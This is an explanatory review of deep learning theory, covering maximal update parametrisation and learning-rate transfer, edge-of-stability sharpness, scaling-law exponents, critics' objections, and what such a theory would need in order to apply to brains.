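In a network with n neurons, each incoming weight in U usually starts with a size of about 1 and each outgoing weight in V with a size of about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes U to U + θV and V to V + θU, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ(U · U)x, and U · U is about n. With θ = 0.1 and x = 1, this term is about 100 for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 for 10,000 neurons, although the output started near 1.

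Dividing the learning rate by n prevents the explosion, but then the incoming weights hardly move and the network becomes lazy. The paper's remedy is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of scaling rules. In this example, V starts with a size of about 1/n, and the learning rate is n for U and 1/n for V. The two main terms of the change are now θ(U · U)/n and θn(V · V), each about 0.1, so the output changes by about 0.2 at any width, and the incoming weights keep learning. For the hidden layers of a transformer trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, μP divides the learning rate by the width.

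In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supported the work on learning mechanics, Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how stresses change with size.

Greg Yang's group tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model beat the published model of the same size on most tests and was comparable to one twice as large. However, the group's own rerun of the original used a different form of attention and less precise arithmetic, so the settings may not explain all of the improvement. A smaller translation experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Tuning a quarter-width copy gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly with the same computing budget.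 Copying settings without μP made training diverge.

The rule works, but perhaps not for the reason its derivation gives. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, write the relative change in a layer's output as

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = A · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖,

where W holds the layer's weights and Y its outputs. A compares how well the update lines up with the inputs with how well the existing weights do. μP assumes that A grows with the square root of the width. In the language models that Kosson and colleagues trained, this was true only briefly. A soon fell to about 1 at every width.

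If we make a network 16 times as wide, μP makes the relative changes to its weights four times smaller, which is right at the start of training but wrong for most of it. Adjusting the weight decay corrects this. Once the shrinking of the weights balances their growth, their relative change is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Multiplying λ by 16 when η is divided by 16 therefore keeps the relative change the same. In models with up to a billion weights, learning rates transferred well with this adjustment and poorly with ordinary weight decay. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as a gentler start to training, and that a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, can largely replace it.

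Transfer is thus the theory's clearest practical success, but also a reason for caution about it. The toy calculation led to a prediction that held in a model with billions of weights, yet it seems to describe only the first part of training. *Tensor Programs V* also points out that the small model must be large enough that its best learning rate no longer changes with size, while its loss must still improve with size, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Why the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller size than the loss does is still only partly understood.

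### Sharpness at the edge of stability

The learning rate also limits how curved the loss can be. Take a single weight x with the loss L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the threshold curvature is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x alternates in sign and shrinks. At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and the swings grow without limit. In a network with many weights, the sharpness takes the place of S. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

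In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others found that training usually reaches this threshold, even with a sensible learning rate. When they trained networks on all the examples at each step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss continued to fall over the long run. With different learning rates, the sharpness leveled off at different values, each matching the prediction.

A quadratic loss explains the threshold but not the plateau, since training should blow up just above it. Simon and colleagues credit Alex Damian and others with the explanation, which involves the third derivatives of the loss. A loss with two weights is enough to illustrate it:

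L = ½yx² − cy.

The curvature along x is y, and gradient descent changes y by η(c − x²/2) per step. While x is small, y rises. Once y passes 2/η, the swings in x grow, and when x² exceeds 2c, y starts to fall. The swings shrink after y drops below 2/η, and y eventually starts to rise again.

Later work describes the whole path of training as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, plus these oscillations, and its predictions closely match experiments on realistic networks. This supports bottom-up theory better than learning-rate transfer does, because the mechanism itself has passed quantitative tests. But the full account covers training on all examples at once, whereas large models train on small random batches, usually with adaptive optimisers. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks but cannot yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic ones.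 Controlling sharpness also does not necessarily control generalisation, because sharp minima sometimes generalise better than flat ones.

### Scaling laws

The loss of a large model falls predictably with the amount of training data, the number of weights and the computation used. For P training examples the law has the form

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ P^(−α).

Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,000 times as much data if the exponent α is 0.1, but 32 times as much if α is 0.2.

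The power law is easy to explain, which is part of the difficulty. If the data fill a d-dimensional space, the typical gap between neighbouring examples is proportional to P^(−1/d). A learner that copies the answer of the nearest example makes errors in proportion to the gap, so its squared error falls as P^(−2/d). With d = 20, the exponent α is 0.1.

Suppose instead that a task consists of many separate skills, and that the k-th most common one is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). If a learner acquires each skill after seeing a fixed number of examples of it, P examples are enough to learn the most common P^(1/(1+a)) skills, up to a constant factor. The loss from the remaining skills falls as P^(−a/(1+a)), so α is again 0.1 when a = 1/9. Measuring α alone cannot distinguish between these two accounts. One would have to measure d or a separately and predict α from it.

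Simon and colleagues list both kinds of explanation, along with superposition, and say that no framework can yet predict scaling exponents across realistic settings. Cagnetta and colleagues have made a start by predicting exponents from the statistics of text, but the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. Scaling laws show that large networks are regular enough to have a theory, but not that anyone has found it.

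### Objections to a theory of deep learning

Researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades, and sceptics take their failure to find one as a sign that none exists. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay, traces much of the loss of optimism about such a theory to a 2016 paper by Zhang and others, which showed that networks can fit random labels. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has only recently become successful, that there are now more researchers and far more phenomena to study, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a good answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but evidence that one is close would have to come from a growing record of predictions made in advance.

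Some also object that solvable models are too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues accept that explaining one will take a long time, but they expect "local theories" of parts of the system to be useful sooner. Learning-rate transfer supports this expectation. But engineers can use a local theory without knowing how it fits with the others, and no one has shown that the existing local theories together explain a whole model.

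Some critics care mainly about a model's abilities, personality and goals, which a theory of weights and gradients might never explain. Simon and colleagues reply that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, the study of behaviour its psychology, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside trained networks, the biology in between. Learning mechanics could help interpretability by defining a "feature" precisely and by showing when features are directions in a network's activity. Interpretability finds phenomena for learning mechanics to explain, such as the waves in networks that learn modular addition. In that case theorists derived much of an algorithm from the training process, so the levels can be connected. For large models, the reply is closer to conceding the critics' point, because learning mechanics would not by itself reveal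 a model's goals or plans.

The best-supported objection is that the missing piece is a theory of data. Text statistics explain why networks represent the months in a circle and help set the scaling exponent, and most of the successful predictions about representations start from the structure of the data. Simon and colleagues answer that we need a theory of learning as well as one of data. The path-finding experiments support them, because networks trained on the same graphs failed or succeeded depending on how many tokens they had to predict at once. Still, theorists know much more about gradient descent than about what makes natural data learnable, so the objection is right that the larger gap is in the theory of data.

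Finally, AI may find the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that experts working with AI will make the breakthroughs, and that a theory people can understand would help with overseeing AI. Their April 2026 forecast already looks less safe, because GPT-6 Astra has since produced the first derivation of the Lyapunov exponents of random networks, though a physicist chose the problem. Their point about oversight does not depend on who finds the theory. The prospect of AI finding it first is an objection to spending a human career on the subject, but if AI succeeded, that would confirm that a theory exists.

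### Independent critics

*Quick Paper Review*, a post by the researcher LawrenceC on the forum LessWrong, argues that the case for *some* theory is stronger than the case for a useful or broad one. By this account, learning mechanics has mostly explained known results, and engineers who train language models say it has not helped them. μP is the main exception, but one can also derive it from a simple toy model or find it by experiment. In the comments, the reviewer adds that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than the rest of deep learning theory combined, because they led to the sparse autoencoders that at least one leading laboratory uses. If so, a toy model's mathematical sophistication does not reliably predict whether it will carry over to large networks.

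Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, the reviewer partly retracted the criticism. The work behind μP turned out to belong to a longer tradition that began with studies of how signals pass through random networks and has made predictions that later held in practice. The reviewer still thinks it is far from established that theory will explain why large networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns.

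The same review notes that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm inside any particular network, which an auditor would need to know. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they should try. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which wants interventions that work in particular cases. The pragmatic approach is easier to test because researchers can check whether an intervention changes the behaviour as intended. But success in known cases gives little reason to expect success in new ones, and a theory would help mainly by providing that reason.

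### What is missing for brains

Anyone who trains an artificial network knows its architecture, data, objective and learning rule, but neuroscientists do not fully know any of these for a human brain. They have mapped the wiring of a few small animals, such as a worm with 302 neurons, but a wiring diagram does not show how strong each synapse is or the rule by which it changes. Hebbian rules describe some changes in synaptic strength, but how a brain determines which synapses to adjust after a mistake is still an open question.

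More data might not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied common methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three video games, then disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling nearly half of them made no difference, and disabling nearly half stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, when disabled. Each of these performs a simple logical operation that the game happens to need and the others don't, so the result doesn't show that the transistor is specialized for that game.

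Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of a point on the screen, much as a neuron's activity varies with a stimulus, but this revealed nothing about what the transistors did. Other methods picked up real signals, such as the chip's clock, but recognising them required prior knowledge of the chip. None of the methods showed how the chip processes instructions.

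Removing parts may be more informative in brains than in chips, because a brain survives the loss of many neurons while a chip can fail with one transistor. The chip study is still strong evidence that a complete recording of a system is not enough to explain how it works. Nanda and colleagues learned something by removing frequencies from their network because they had already worked out from its weights what the frequencies might do. Neuroscientists could use trained toy networks, like the chip, to check a method against known answers before applying it to a brain.

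A good theory of artificial networks might not apply to brains, because brains seem to learn from far less data. Ganguli estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, roughly 100,000 times the 100 million or so that a person encounters. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 240,000 years to read the model's training text.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which learns many languages and more subjects than any person knows. People also see, touch and experiment, and have teachers who choose what to show them. They start with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts from random weights. Ganguli doubts that more sights and sounds could account for people's ability to discover new physics. A fairer test would be to train a model on 100 million words and compare it with a person on everyday language alone. The gap would probably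 be smaller.

Ganguli compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts that training a model can draw, about six orders of magnitude more. These figures measure power rather than total energy, and a brain learns for much longer than a model trains. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, while training at 20 megawatts for 90 days uses about 43,000, roughly 12,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude. Millions of people can then use copies of the trained model, whereas every child has to learn afresh. Ganguli attributes much of the gap to digital hardware, which uses energy to make every operation fast and reliable, while neurons are slow and often fail. The toy models of learning explain little about this gap because they treat weights as exact numbers and leave out the energy needed to compute with them.

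These theories ought to be able to address the gap in data between people and language models. With a scaling exponent of 0.14, close to the one predicted for Wikipedia text, a model trained on 100,000 times less data would have about five times the avoidable loss. If people really do learn language well from that little text, they are on a different curve from the models. A theory that covered both brains and machines would have to derive both curves and identify which differences in wiring, learning rule or experience separate them.
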